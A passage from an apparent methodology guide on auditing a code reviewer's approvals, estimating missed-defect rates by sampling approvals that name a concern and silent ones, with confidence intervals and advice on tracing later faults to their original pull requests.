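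The team draws 40 of the 80 at random, and two people check each concern against the code and the policy. In 12 cases the concern is real and should have blocked the change, so these are documented approvals. That is 30% of the sample, which suggests about 24 of the 80. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 18% to 45%, or 14 to 36 approvals. If an author fixed the fault before merging, the verdict was still wrong, but the team should note that no harm followed.

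The auditors also check these 40 changes for other faults, because a review may raise a trivial concern and overlook a serious defect, which would count as a missed defect. In this example they find no other faults.

Silent approvals take longer to check because the auditors have to search the whole change themselves. The team samples 400 of the 920 and finds 10 (2.5%) with a fault that should have blocked the change. At that rate, about 23 of the 920 would have a missed defect. The last row of the table shows what the team would have learned from checking only 40 silent approvals.

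| Group | Approvals | Checked | Wrong approvals found | Estimate for the group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a concern | 80 | 40 | 12 | 24 | 14–36 |
| Silent | 920 | 400 | 10 | 23 | 13–42 |
| Silent, with a smaller sample | 920 | 40 | 1 | 23 | 4–118 |

The two failures are about equally common, so the team needs both kinds of repair. The team could not have learned this from a sample of 40 silent approvals, because the result would be consistent with anything from 4 to 118 missed defects. Each approval in that small sample represents 23 in the group, whereas each one in the sample of concerns represents two. A sample of 40 would also have a 36% chance of containing no faulty changes.

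Finding no faults in a small sample is weak reassurance. Lijo gives a rule of thumb for sample size, which is to divide 3 by the highest error rate the team will accept. If that many cases contain no errors, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than that limit. For a limit of 1%, the team would need to check about 300 silent approvals and find all of them sound.

Checking 400 silent approvals at an hour each would take 400 hours. The team could spread the work over several quarters or focus on risky changes. On CRBugBench, reviewers were less likely to find bugs in large changes, in changes that mixed several kinds of file, and in bug fixes. If the team samples such changes more heavily, it needs to estimate their error rate separately and weight it by how many such changes there are. Otherwise the overall estimate will be too high.

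The figure for missed defects is probably still too low, because the auditors will overlook some faults themselves. They also can't calculate the naming rate or the approval rate after naming from this audit, since both depend on the changes the reviewer blocked. A third sample, drawn from blocked changes, would let them estimate both rates and find false alarms.

If the team blocked every change whose review names a functional concern, it would stop an estimated 24 faulty changes and 56 sound ones. If it instead required written dispositions, someone would have to account for the concerns in all 80 reviews, but the sound changes could still merge.

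### Tracing later faults to the original review

Some faults will become known only after the audit. For each one, the team can find the pull request that introduced it and read the saved review to see whether the reviewer described the fault. The team can also use these cases to check the auditors' work, because a fault may be in a change they had judged sound.

Traced faults can't replace the samples, because many faults stay hidden or surface late. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that 4.5% of merged pull requests by AI agents had a verified follow-up fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for people's pull requests. The figure excludes faults that nobody noticed in that time.

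The team also needs evidence that the pull request caused the fault. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) loosely linked the two by counting any bug fix that the same author opened in the same repository within seven days. The base rate was 45.5%. AI-labelled pull requests preceded a fix 5.3 percentage points more often than others, but they also preceded a new feature 4.8 points more often. Most of the apparent increase in fixes therefore came from authors who were busier.

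Tracing the changed lines with `git blame` gives a closer link, but it works only if the fix alters or removes an existing line. The fix for the weather service would only add the bounds check back, so the team would have to search the history of `read_sample` for the pull request that deleted the check.
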